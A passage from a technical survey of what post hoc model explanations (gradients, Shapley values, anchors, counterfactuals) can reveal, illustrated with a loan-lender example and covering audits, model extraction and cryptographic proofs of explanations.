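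| Marginal Shapley values | A tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | That the model is one tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | That the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Only that the model is a tree |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | That the tree has limited depth, or how fast the score can change and the counterfactual's own score |
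| Nearest counterfactual | | Only that the model is a tree or a continuous function |

### Gradients and small wiggles

If the model is linear, the output and the gradient together determine it completely. Tiny wiggles are enough to destroy this certainty. With income $x$ in thousands of pounds and an applicant at $x = 40$, compare

$$f(x) = 0.40 + 0.01(x-40), \qquad g(x) = f(x) - 0.001\sin\big(20(x-40)\big)$$

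The two scores never differ by more than 0.001, but the gradient at 40 is $0.01$ for $f$ and $0.01 - 0.02 = -0.01$ for $g$. An applicant who receives the gradient for $g$ could conclude that a raise would lower their score, although an extra £5,000 would add about 0.05 under either model.

The general proof works the same way. Nobody in a finite random sample has exactly the applicant's features, so some small neighbourhood of the applicant contains no one else. We can adjust any model that fits the output at $x_0$ inside that neighbourhood so that it also has the reported gradient. This leaves the sample's outputs unchanged, so every list of outputs that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't prevent this, because the gradient can still change direction very quickly.

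A limit on how fast the gradient changes does prevent it. If the slope is $s$ and changes by at most $\beta$ for each extra £1,000, a raise of $h$ thousand pounds adds at least $sh - \beta h^2/2$ to the score. With $s = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$, a raise of £10,000 adds at least 0.05, and no other raise guarantees more. An applicant who scores 0.40 and needs 0.50 therefore cannot be sure that any raise will get them the loan, even though the explanation is informative.

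A lender could also report a radius around the applicant within which the gradient changes slowly. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes gradients informative even if the recipient otherwise knows only that the gradient is continuous and limited in size. The applicant would have to trust the radius, since checking it could take many queries to the model.

### Shapley values and the depth of a tree

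Marginal Shapley values depend on rows far from the applicant, but a recipient still can't learn from them what a tree of unlimited depth outputs for a random sample of people if the features are continuous. Apart from the average output, the applicant's Shapley values depend only on rows that share at least one value with the applicant. A random sample will contain no such rows, because nobody in it will have exactly the same income or loan amount. The tree can therefore put each person in the sample in a tiny leaf of their own, with any output, without changing the output for any row that shares a value with the applicant. One more leaf elsewhere can bring the average back to where it was, so the applicant's Shapley values stay the same.

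If the model is a tree of depth 2, explaining one applicant's score can rule out some combinations of scores for other applicants. Such a tree checks at most two conditions for each applicant and has at most four leaves, so it can produce at most four different scores. Suppose an applicant scores 0.40 and the Shapley values add up to $-0.30$, which means the model's average output is 0.70. Before the explanation, three other applicants could have scored 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, since a tree could have one leaf for each of the four people. But that tree would have no leaves left and would never output more than 0.40, so its average could not be 0.70, and the explanation rules out this combination. A tree of depth 3 has up to eight leaves, and the extra ones could have scores high enough to bring the average up to 0.70.

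In this example, all the information comes from the average output, which the lender could publish without computing any Shapley values. Günther and colleagues' proof for trees of limited depth also relies on the average. It shows that the scores taken together are informative, but not that the way they are divided among the features adds any information.

Additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, are the best case for Shapley values. As in a linear model, each score is then exactly that feature's contribution minus its average:

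$$f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

Even so, the scores are uninformative if each $f_j$ can be a tree of any depth, because $f_1$ alone can fit any sample without changing its value at the applicant or its average. A boosted model of one-split trees is a sum of this kind, so knowing that every tree is shallow doesn't help a recipient who doesn't know how many trees there are.

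When two features always coincide, as loan size and repayment did in the five-year loan example, Shapley values can be uninformative even for very simple models. With two features, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)], \qquad \phi_1 - \phi_2 = v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$$

The recipient can learn only the average output from the sum, and this theorem assumes they already know it. The difference compares the applicant's loan paired with other people's repayments against the applicant's repayment paired with other people's loans. Those combinations never occur, so the scores add no information about any real applicant. The theorem holds for models that are constant within each cell of a grid. Shapley values are informative for these models when the data fill the whole grid.

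### Anchors and counterfactuals

The inventors of LIME proposed anchors in 2018 as a more definite kind of local explanation. An approved applicant might learn that 95% of people with an income over £30,000 and a loan under £10,000 are also approved. The 95% is the anchor's precision. If the model can be a tree of any depth, this anchor is uninformative, because for any thousand people who meet the rule, some tree with the same precision refuses them all. The tree gives each of them a leaf so small that together the leaves cover less than 5% of the rule's probability, then refuses just enough others to bring the precision to exactly 95%. A perfect anchor is informative because a precision of 100% leaves no room for such leaves.

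This result depends on a very strict standard. If the lender fixes its model first and ten people who meet the rule then apply at random, the chance that the model refuses all ten is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. That outcome is still possible under the theorem because some tree produces it. A random person who meets a 95% anchor will therefore probably be approved, but approval isn't certain for any particular person. By the same standard, even a million of the model's outputs would be uninformative about a new applicant if the tree could have any depth. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability to future research.

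What an applicant can learn from a counterfactual depends on whether the search found the nearest point with a different label or just some point with a different label. If it found the nearest, everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. The applicant then knows the decision across a whole region, so the counterfactual is informative for trees of any depth and for all continuous functions. This guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. An applicant whose nearest counterfactual is £5,000 more income knows that £4,000 more would have failed, but not whether £6,000 more would succeed.

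Practical searches seldom give that guarantee. Without it, a counterfactual gives the recipient the model's label at only one point, and a rich enough class of models can fit that point along with any sample. Finding the smallest change to a single feature doesn't help either, because with continuous features the chance of drawing someone who differs from the applicant in exactly one feature is zero.

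A depth limit helps here too, though perhaps less than an applicant would hope. Suppose the model is a depth-2 tree that uses only income. It refuses an applicant at £40,000, and the lender reports that it would approve £45,000. Before this explanation, all eight patterns of decisions are possible for three other people earning £50,000, £60,000 and £70,000. The explanation rules out only the pattern refuse, approve, refuse, which would need five leaves, one for each stretch of income between changes of decision, when the tree has only four. In three of the seven remaining patterns, the model refuses the person earning £50,000.

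The recipient can draw a more useful conclusion if they know how fast the score can change and the lender also reports the counterfactual's score. Suppose £45,000 scores 0.56, the threshold is 0.50, and the score changes by at most 0.04 per £1,000. Then every otherwise identical applicant between £43,500 and £46,500 gets approval.

### Why many explanations do not rescue one

Analysts often collect explanations for many individuals, such as by averaging their SHAP values, to understand the whole model. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, where the baseline is seeing only the outputs for the same people. For gradients, the proof alters the model in a separate small neighbourhood around each person. For Shapley values, the rows that share a feature value with any of those people still have a total probability of zero. For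 counterfactuals, each explanation adds one more point that the model has to fit.

Overlapping anchors are an exception, because two imperfect anchors can together imply a perfect one. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 applicants earn over £30,000, and the lender approves 75% of them, refusing 50. Of those 200, 100 have been in their job for less than a year, and the lender approves 50% of these, also refusing 50. These must be the same 50 people, so the lender approves everyone who earns over £30,000 and has been in their job for at least a year.

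The negative theorems assume an honest provider and exactly computed explanations, so a provider can't avoid their conclusions through good faith or more computing power. The positive theorems establish only that an explanation rules out something. They don't show what it rules out, how a person could work that out or whether it matters to that person. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

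### Can the scores reveal whether the output rises or falls?

A recipient often has a specific question, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as a statistical test. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of how the model responds when one feature moves within a given distance of the applicant's value. Let the specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right over all models that fit the first description, and the sensitivity the lowest chance over all that fit the second. Guessing at random makes the two add up to 1. The theorem is that, for a moderately rich class of models, no way of reading the scores does better:

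$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The result applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline average, and linear if, in an additive model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values meet both conditions.

With a single feature, completeness forces the score to be $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. If the model gives 0.40 at the applicant's income and averages 0.70 over the baseline, the score is $-0.30$, whether the output rises or falls around that income. More generally, we can fix any behaviour near the applicant and change the model further away until the score takes any chosen value. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways near the applicant and have identical scores, so no rule for inferring the response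 from the score can be right about both. The proof requires a baseline that includes values outside this neighbourhood and a model class that includes piecewise linear functions with a few pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

The theorem shows that no rule for reading these scores is reliable for every model in such a class. It does not imply that the scores are right only half the time on models that people actually train. It also doesn't apply if the recipient knows that the model is linear, in which case the scores recover the direction of the effect. The theorem doesn't cover gradients, because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' result, because how small the change must be depends on how quickly the gradient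 changes, which the recipient may not know.

The theorem applies to practical uses of explanations. In a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a value of zero doesn't guarantee this. Nor do the scores guarantee a correct answer about whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray, or whether an applicant should raise or lower some feature.

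A worst case could still be rare, so they also considered an average over curves of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They conclude that at $x = 1$ the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. That is correct if the baseline averages zero. With $n = 2$ and a baseline split equally between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, for example, the sign is wrong about 31% of the time. But the error rate depends heavily on how far the baseline is from the input. Their stated condition also allows a baseline of 0.9, which gives the wrong sign less than 1% of the time.

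Their experiments are better evidence about trained models. For each of five tables of data, one of them about credit approval, and three sets of images, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test examples. They moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded how the output for the correct answer changed. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image features were single pixels, which few users would ask about. The test also held all other features fixed, so it measured only how the model responds when one feature is edited.

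### Telling when the model is wrong

A loan officer who sees the model's prediction wants to know something else, namely whether the applicant will in fact repay. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things that a person might understand better: the true outcome, the model's prediction, and whether the two differ. They then draw a causal diagram of what each depends on. An ordinary post hoc explanation $E$ depends only on the model $f$ and the row $X$, so once these are fixed it carries no further information about the true outcome $Y$:

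$$Y \perp E \mid X, f$$

An explanation can help a person guess a model's prediction if they haven't seen it. Chen and colleagues conclude that once a person has seen the prediction, an explanation cannot improve their understanding of the outcome or of the model's errors unless they have some intuition about the task. Without that intuition, a person with an explanation also can't do better than the model alone.

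In one example, an alien sorts texts by topic but knows no human language. The alien learns from a highlighted "basketball" that the model connects this string of letters with sport, but not whether the connection is right. A human reader can judge whether the highlighted feature is relevant and whether it pushes the prediction in a sensible direction. Developers can likewise use explanations to find bugs because they often already know the correct answer.

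The result assumes that the model's prediction is its best guess, and it defines understanding an error narrowly. Suppose the officer sees only labels, and one applicant's counterfactual is extremely close to their real row. The applicant is then near the boundary between approval and refusal, where models tend to make more mistakes. The officer could use this to judge which predictions are less reliable without knowing anything about loans. But as long as each prediction is more likely right than wrong, the officer would make the most correct decisions by always following the model, so the claim about performance still holds.

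Chen and colleagues also ran a study in which 242 participants used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. Each participant saw eight cases with a prediction and a highlighted feature, both made up by the researchers. For 106 participants, the researchers labelled the features only A and B, to remove any intuition about them. These participants agreed with the prediction 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names.

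Among the participants shown real names, 70 believed, as the researchers expected, that education matters more than age and that both go with higher income. When the prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 90.7% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% if it highlighted age. The predictions were the same, so the explanation caused the difference of about 7 points. Reversing the prediction had a far larger effect, reducing agreement to 22.1% with education highlighted and 25.0% with age highlighted.

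The study supports the premise that people use their intuitions to judge explanations, but it doesn't test the theorem, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It also measured whether participants agreed with invented predictions, not whether they got better at spotting real errors.

### Explanation as communication

Günther and colleagues' class of possible models and Chen and colleagues' intuitions both describe what the recipient already has in mind. Philosophers who treat explanation as communication also start with the listener's existing beliefs. In Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, the listener assigns probabilities to the possible causal situations, and a cooperative speaker chooses the message that will help this listener most. In their example, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she answers that she has just been in Rome. He infers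 that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. If he already knew that it had rained in Rome all week, the same answer would puzzle him.

They measure how good a message $m$ is by how much it improves the listener's choices:

$$\text{Goodness}(m) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid m)\,R(a) - \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,R(a)$$

Here $\pi_0(a)$ and $\pi(a \mid m)$ are the probabilities that the listener takes action $a$ before and after hearing the message, and $R(a)$ is what the action is worth in the actual situation. The result can be zero or negative. The lender advised the applicant to earn more, so they changed jobs, and the lender refused them again. Suppose that without the advice they would have stayed in their old job and qualified a year later. If the loan is worth 1 and a refusal 0, the goodness of the advice was $-1$, even though it was a true statement about the model and, as the nearest counterfactual,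 informative.

Harding and colleagues model people explaining things to each other, and the listener in their model also reasons about why the speaker chose this message and not another. A loan applicant given an automatically generated explanation may do the same and think that the lender mentioned income because income is the thing to change. But SHAP programs and counterfactual searches don't select their output based on the applicant's options, so this inference has no basis.

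Probabilities can also represent partial evidence, which Günther and colleagues' definition leaves out. Suppose a recipient has no idea whether a £5,000 raise would increase the score, but is 80% sure that the score is nearly a straight line over that range. In the other 20% of cases, the gradient is no better than a coin flip. After receiving a positive gradient, the recipient should put the chance that the raise helps at $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, up from 0.5. If the model is in fact jagged, the true chance is still 0.5 and the recipient is badly overconfident. The gradient is useful only if the recipient's belief about the model is sound, and the recipient cannot check that belief from the explanation.

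### Explanations as heuristics

Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) goes further and defends their use by doctors. Critics argue that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning and so give a false sense of understanding. Hatherley and colleagues reply that we rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached a judgement either, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false.

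Hatherley and colleagues' best evidence is a 2024 study of diagnostic accuracy by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted parts of the image than when it gave only its prediction. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern tables of data and what can be inferred from an explanation with certainty. It is also what we would expect from Chen and colleagues' argument, since a radiologist, unlike most patients, can see whether a highlighted patch looks like a lesion. Hatherley and colleagues also cite less favourable studies, including one in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the system.

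The comparison with scientific models is weaker. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows when that is safe and roughly how large the error will be. SHAP scores come with no such range of validity. The comparison with human experts also falls short, because a patient can ask a doctor follow-up questions and get answers that fit the patient's situation.

Post hoc explanations are easiest to defend when they are used for debugging. A developer who sees a high importance score for a patient's record number can remove that column, retrain the model and see what changes. The explanation only has to suggest a good place to look, and a false lead wastes an afternoon. A refused applicant may spend a year on a false lead, with no way to test it first.

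Hatherley and colleagues recommend giving clinicians other information alongside the explanation, such as the system's reliability, its training data and the cases it is known to handle badly. A lender could do the same and include the kind of fact that Günther and colleagues' theorems require, such as the depth of its tree or a limit on how much the score can change per £1,000. General assurances about careful design would not be enough, because they don't rule out any pattern of decisions.

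## Proofs about explaining and checking a model without full access

Günther and colleagues' theorems assume honest explanations, but a refused applicant cannot tell whether an explanation is honest. The lender, as the provider, holds the model and computes and sends the explanation, so it could invent a plausible reason or correctly explain a different model from the one that made the decision. An auditor who checks explanations on the applicants' behalf may, like them, see only the decisions and explanations.

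### How many applicants an audit needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether applicants could catch false explanations by pooling the explanations they receive. Their auditor sees the decision and explanation for each of $n$ randomly sampled applicants, but cannot submit invented applicants.

They treat an explanation of the decision on $x$ as a region $R_x$ around the applicant and a simple rule $g_x$ that should reproduce the model's decisions there. For an anchor, the region might be everyone with an income over £30,000 and a loan under £10,000, and the rule gives them all the same decision. For a gradient, the region is a small ball around the applicant and the rule is linear. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

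$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\big[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\,\big]$$

If an anchor implies that the lender approves everyone in the region, but the lender refuses 20% of them, the local loss is 0.2. The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ and tries to estimate how many applicants received an explanation with a local loss of at least $\gamma$. An explanation that passes this test could still mislead in other ways, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider passing it necessary but not sufficient for trust.

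The difficulty of the audit depends on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. If every region contains at least 5% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50 or more people from each, and the auditor can compare the decisions they received with the rule. If a region contains one person in a million, the sample will almost certainly include nobody else from it, and the auditor cannot tell an invented explanation from a true one.

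Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the relative error that the auditor tolerates in the threshold $\gamma$, $\varepsilon_2$ the error tolerated in the estimated share of applicants, and $\varepsilon$ the larger of the two. For every auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality $\lambda$ such that the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time whenever

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\varepsilon}}$$

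where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. In the other direction, one method gives an accurate estimate with high probability from a sample of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. It splits the sample in two and uses the people in one half to check the explanations given to the other. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly as $1/\lambda$. An auditor might hope to do better by combining many weak checks, each based on one or two people in a region. The proof of the lower bound rules this out by constructing models for which a handful of people per region give no information at all about the quality of the explanations.

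Regions can shrink quickly as the number of features $d$ grows. In one example, applicants lie on three concentric spheres, and the model treats those on the middle sphere differently from the rest. For anyone on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or has a region containing at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. Each extra feature therefore divides the maximum size of an accurate region by three. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the constants from the proof, the lower bound becomes $1/(2592\,\lambda^{0.92})$. Setting $\lambda = 3^{1-d}$ gives the following figures.

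| Features | Largest share of applicants in the region | Sample size at which an audit can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 84,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 2.1 billion |

The last column understates the problem, since with 20 features the auditor would need 1.2 billion applicants to expect one in the region. The table also combines two theorems about slightly different explanations. The lower bound uses boxes with a constant rule, while the sphere example uses balls with a linear rule. The table shows how fast the difficulty grows but not what a particular lender's audit would require.

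Both theorems describe bad cases. An anchor based on two or three features can cover a large share of applicants, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that such anchors can be auditable. Their results don't cover Shapley values, because the region where those scores are supposed to hold is unclear.

### What changes when the auditor can query or read the model

An auditor who can submit invented applicants can create a thousand in a region, rather than wait for real ones, and compare the model's decisions with the rule. However, the local loss is calculated over real applicants, and some of the invented ones may be off-distribution inputs. A lender could therefore fail this test because of how its model scores loans that nobody would request. An auditor who can also read the parameters can recompute a gradient and compare it with the one the lender reported.

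Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think more access could remove the obstacle, but they leave open what kind. Access also comes in degrees, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures by the number of a network's hidden layers the auditor can read. The paper studies how this access trades off against the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own model. One of its test cases is whether a developer reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input.

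If the explanations are honest, an auditor who chooses the inputs may need very few queries. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, consider an auditor who wants to know whether a linear model uses a certain feature, such as age. Without explanations, the auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in age and look for different decisions. If 1% of such pairs would get different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. With explanations, a single counterfactual is enough, because the nearest point with the other decision, measured in a straight line, differs from the applicant in exactly the features with non-zero weights.

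How much a counterfactual helps an auditor depends on how distance is measured. For the lender that adds income to four times the years in the job, the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance changes both features. Under Wachter and colleagues' distance, it changes only income, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model ignores time in the job. The type of explanation also matters. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing from anchors beyond the decisions themselves, although typical anchors reduced the number of queries in Yadav and colleagues' experiments.

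A dishonest lender could report a counterfactual that leaves age unchanged. The auditor could confirm with one query that this row gets the other decision, but not that it is the nearest such row.

### When the provider and the recipient want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a lender can make a decision hard to contest without lying, because it can choose among many explanations that are all correct by some accepted method. This is an adversarial context, since a refused applicant may want to contest the decision and the lender benefits from making that difficult. In what they call a cooperative context, everyone wants the most helpful explanation, as when a company builds a system for detecting skin cancer together with the doctors who will use it.

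It first chooses the explanation method, and LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches often give different reasons for the same decision. It also chooses the settings, such as the size of LIME's neighbourhood, and the reference data for methods that need them. Finally, it chooses the model, and several equally accurate models may have different explanations.

The lender's score illustrates the effect of the reference data. It is income in thousands of pounds plus four times the years in the job, so an applicant with £48,000 and two years scores 56. In a linear model, each marginal Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. Suppose all applicants average £50,000 and five years, while those at this applicant's branch average £60,000 and two and a half years.

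$$\text{All applicants:}\quad \phi_{\text{income}} = 48 - 50 = -2, \qquad \phi_{\text{years}} = 4(2 - 5) = -12$$

$$\text{Same branch:}\quad \phi_{\text{income}} = 48 - 60 = -12, \qquad \phi_{\text{years}} = 4(2 - 2.5) = -2$$

Both groups have an average score of 70, so even an applicant who knew the base value couldn't tell which group the lender had used. The lender can blame the refusal mainly on a short time in the job or mainly on a low income, and either explanation would be correct.

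Bordt and colleagues found the same freedom in standard datasets. For a common type of model trained on German credit records with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a boosted tree model also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even when they made the same prediction for a person.

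They argue that an examiner therefore has no single right explanation to check against. An examiner with the source code and training data can confirm that the bank followed its stated method, but cannot show that another reasonable method would have been the correct one. An examiner who can query the model doesn't need the bank's explanations and can, for instance, look for discrimination by comparing approval rates between groups directly.

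The argument about ambiguity is convincing as long as the provider chooses the method, settings and reference data. If a regulator fixed these in advance, each model would have one correct explanation for each applicant, apart from variation due to random sampling, although the lender would still choose the model. The claim that explanations are redundant is too broad. *XAudit* shows that one honest counterfactual can replace hundreds of queries, although an examiner can't count on honesty in an adversarial context. The claim also doesn't help a refused applicant, who cannot query the model at all.

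### How much an explanation discloses about the model

Lenders also have reasons to limit access, since a competitor could copy the model and applicants could learn to game it. Explanations make both easier, so a more useful explanation can reveal more of what the lender wants to keep secret, as Barocas and colleagues also point out.

A linear model is the extreme case because one gradient and one output determine it completely. With 100 features, it has 100 weights and a constant, so someone who saw only outputs would need 101 to determine it.

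Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer (which they count as two layers) of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Each of the $h$ hidden units computes a weighted sum of the $d$ features and replaces negative values with zero. With high probability, on the order of $h \log h$ gradients and outputs are enough to recover a function identical to $f$. This number doesn't depend on $d$, whereas recovery from outputs alone requires on the order of $dh$ outputs. For example, a network with 100 features and 10 hidden units has 1,010 parameters. A gradient and an output together provide at most 101 numbers, so any method needs at least 10 such pairs. The theorem's bound is within a logarithmic factor of this minimum.

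The theorem requires the weight vectors $A_i$ to be linearly independent, which excludes networks with more hidden units than features. It also doesn't cover deeper networks. But in experiments on two standard image datasets, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to copy a model by orders of magnitude, even when the person copying it didn't know its type.

How much counterfactuals disclose about a model depends on the distance measure. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that one exact nearest counterfactual determines a linear model's decision boundary if the distance is smooth, as straight-line distance is. If the distance has corners, as Wachter and colleagues' sum of absolute changes does, they prove that 101 counterfactuals are enough for a model with 100 features, and in general one more than the number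 of features. If the counterfactuals include a safety margin, 101 decisions are also required for the proof. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a lender would be safe if it disclosed fewer counterfactuals or decisions.

A lender may give counterfactuals only to people it refuses. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) show that this does little to protect a linear model. If the model refuses a share $v$ of all possible inputs, $n$ random queries reveal the boundary with probability $1 - (1-v)^n$. With $v = 0.3$, ten queries reveal it 97% of the time.

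Curved boundaries are harder to recover. If the approved inputs form a smooth convex region, the expected share of inputs on which a copy disagrees with the original shrinks as $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of counterfactuals and $d$ is the number of features. With 21 features, halving the disagreement takes about 1,000 times as many counterfactuals. Real models may be much easier to copy than this rate suggests. On four datasets about income, reoffending and credit, copies made with 400 queries agreed with the original neural networks on 94% to 99% of test cases.

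Trees can be copied perfectly, according to Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, if the person asking gets exact nearest counterfactuals and can restrict the search to any part of the input space. Where $s_i$ is the number of different thresholds that the model uses for feature $i$, their analysis implies a maximum of

$$2\prod_i (s_i + 1) - 1$$

queries. This is 249 for three features with four thresholds each, but almost 20 million for ten such features.

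One counterfactual can be enough to copy a model, while a million explanations may be too few to audit it, because the person copying the model chooses the inputs, knows roughly what type of model it is and can usually rely on the explanations being true. Applicants who pool their letters have none of these advantages. A lender that publishes explanations through an open query service could therefore let a competitor copy its model without becoming accountable to the people it refuses.

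### Proving that an explanation is correct without revealing the model

Cryptography offers a way to check an explanation while the model stays secret. One of the two tools it uses is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender combines its model's weights $W$ with a random number $\rho$ and publishes the resulting string, $\mathrm{Commit}(W; \rho)$. Nobody can work out the weights from this string, and the lender cannot later find different weights that match it.

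The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing anything else about the data. An honest prover can always prove a correct calculation, and a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of passing the check with an incorrect one.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine these tools for LIME. For a lender, the procedure would work as follows.

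1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its model's weights. The structure of the model is public, and LIME's settings are either public or covered by a commitment.
2. An applicant sends in their data and a random number. The lender adds this number to a secret one that it committed to earlier, and the sum determines which altered inputs LIME will use. Neither side can steer the selection.
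3. The lender runs LIME on the committed model, using these inputs, to get the coefficients.
4. The lender constructs a zero-knowledge proof that it did all this correctly. Repeating the whole fit inside the proof would be slow. Instead, the lender supplies a lower bound on the fitting error that any coefficients could achieve, and proves that the error of its own coefficients is very close to this bound.
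5. The applicant receives the decision, the coefficients and the proof, and checks the proof against the published commitment.

The applicant doesn't need anyone else's data, so the size of the region the explanation covers no longer matters. The lender also can't use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or change its model for certain applicants.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features, using 300 altered inputs per explanation. For small neural networks with 16 units per layer, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most 13 kilobytes. Converting the networks to the whole-number arithmetic that these proofs require lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

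They also tried a variant that first finds a nearby point with the other decision and runs LIME there, because LIME explains very little when every point in the neighbourhood gets the same decision. The variant's explanations were at least as faithful to the model as those of ordinary LIME, but creating a proof took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for ordinary LIME with the same settings.

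These networks had fewer than a thousand weights, so a large model could require much more computation. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proves the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. However, the system doesn't need to run the model on individual inputs, whereas LIME does.

The explanation still reveals information about the model, even though the proof reveals none. For example, if the committed model is linear, LIME's coefficients will be close to the model's weights.

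The lender also chooses the model before committing to it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations, and the proof would still be valid. They suggest adding a proof that the lender trained the model correctly, but this would not be enough if the lender could choose the training data to suit its purpose.

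*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this kind of gap in cryptographic certificates of accuracy, fairness and privacy. One model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy, but was right in fewer than 30% of new cases from the same distribution. The cryptography worked as intended, but it certified the model only on data that the provider had seen in advance. Six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable. Luck and colleagues propose testing the model on data that are independent of both the model and its training data.

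A valid proof doesn't make an explanation good, even if the model was trained honestly. In the five-year loan example, LIME assigned a small repayment a coefficient of $-1$ because the model gave an odd score to a loan that cannot exist. ExpProof would certify such a coefficient as correct, so the applicant would have a cryptographic guarantee for a reason unrelated to any real loan.

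## Experiments with known answers and with substitute models

The proofs show that explanations can mislead, but not how far they usually do. Experiments with known answers can measure that.

### A simulation with correlated features

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, tested how correlation between features affects four common explanation methods in *Explainability in machine learning*. They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In one, the features were independent. In the other, the median absolute correlation between two features was about 0.20, and a few pairs were more strongly correlated. The outcome in both datasets was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise.

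On each dataset they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They then compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by true weight, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

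Agreement on the ten most important features was close to 1 for every method when the features were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs agreement was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no true weight moved into the top ten.

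Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation makes these explanations unreliable. But 50 features form 1,225 pairs, and the few strongly correlated pairs may have caused most of the unreliability. Comparing only two datasets can't separate their effect from that of the many weakly correlated ones.

### Which answer is the correct one?

The simulation compares each explanation with the process that produced the data, but a trained model may work differently from that process. Suppose that whether people repay five-year loans depends only on the loan amount, but the lender's model uses the monthly repayment instead and predicts just as well. An explanation that attributes the predictions entirely to the monthly repayment would be right about the model but fail this test.

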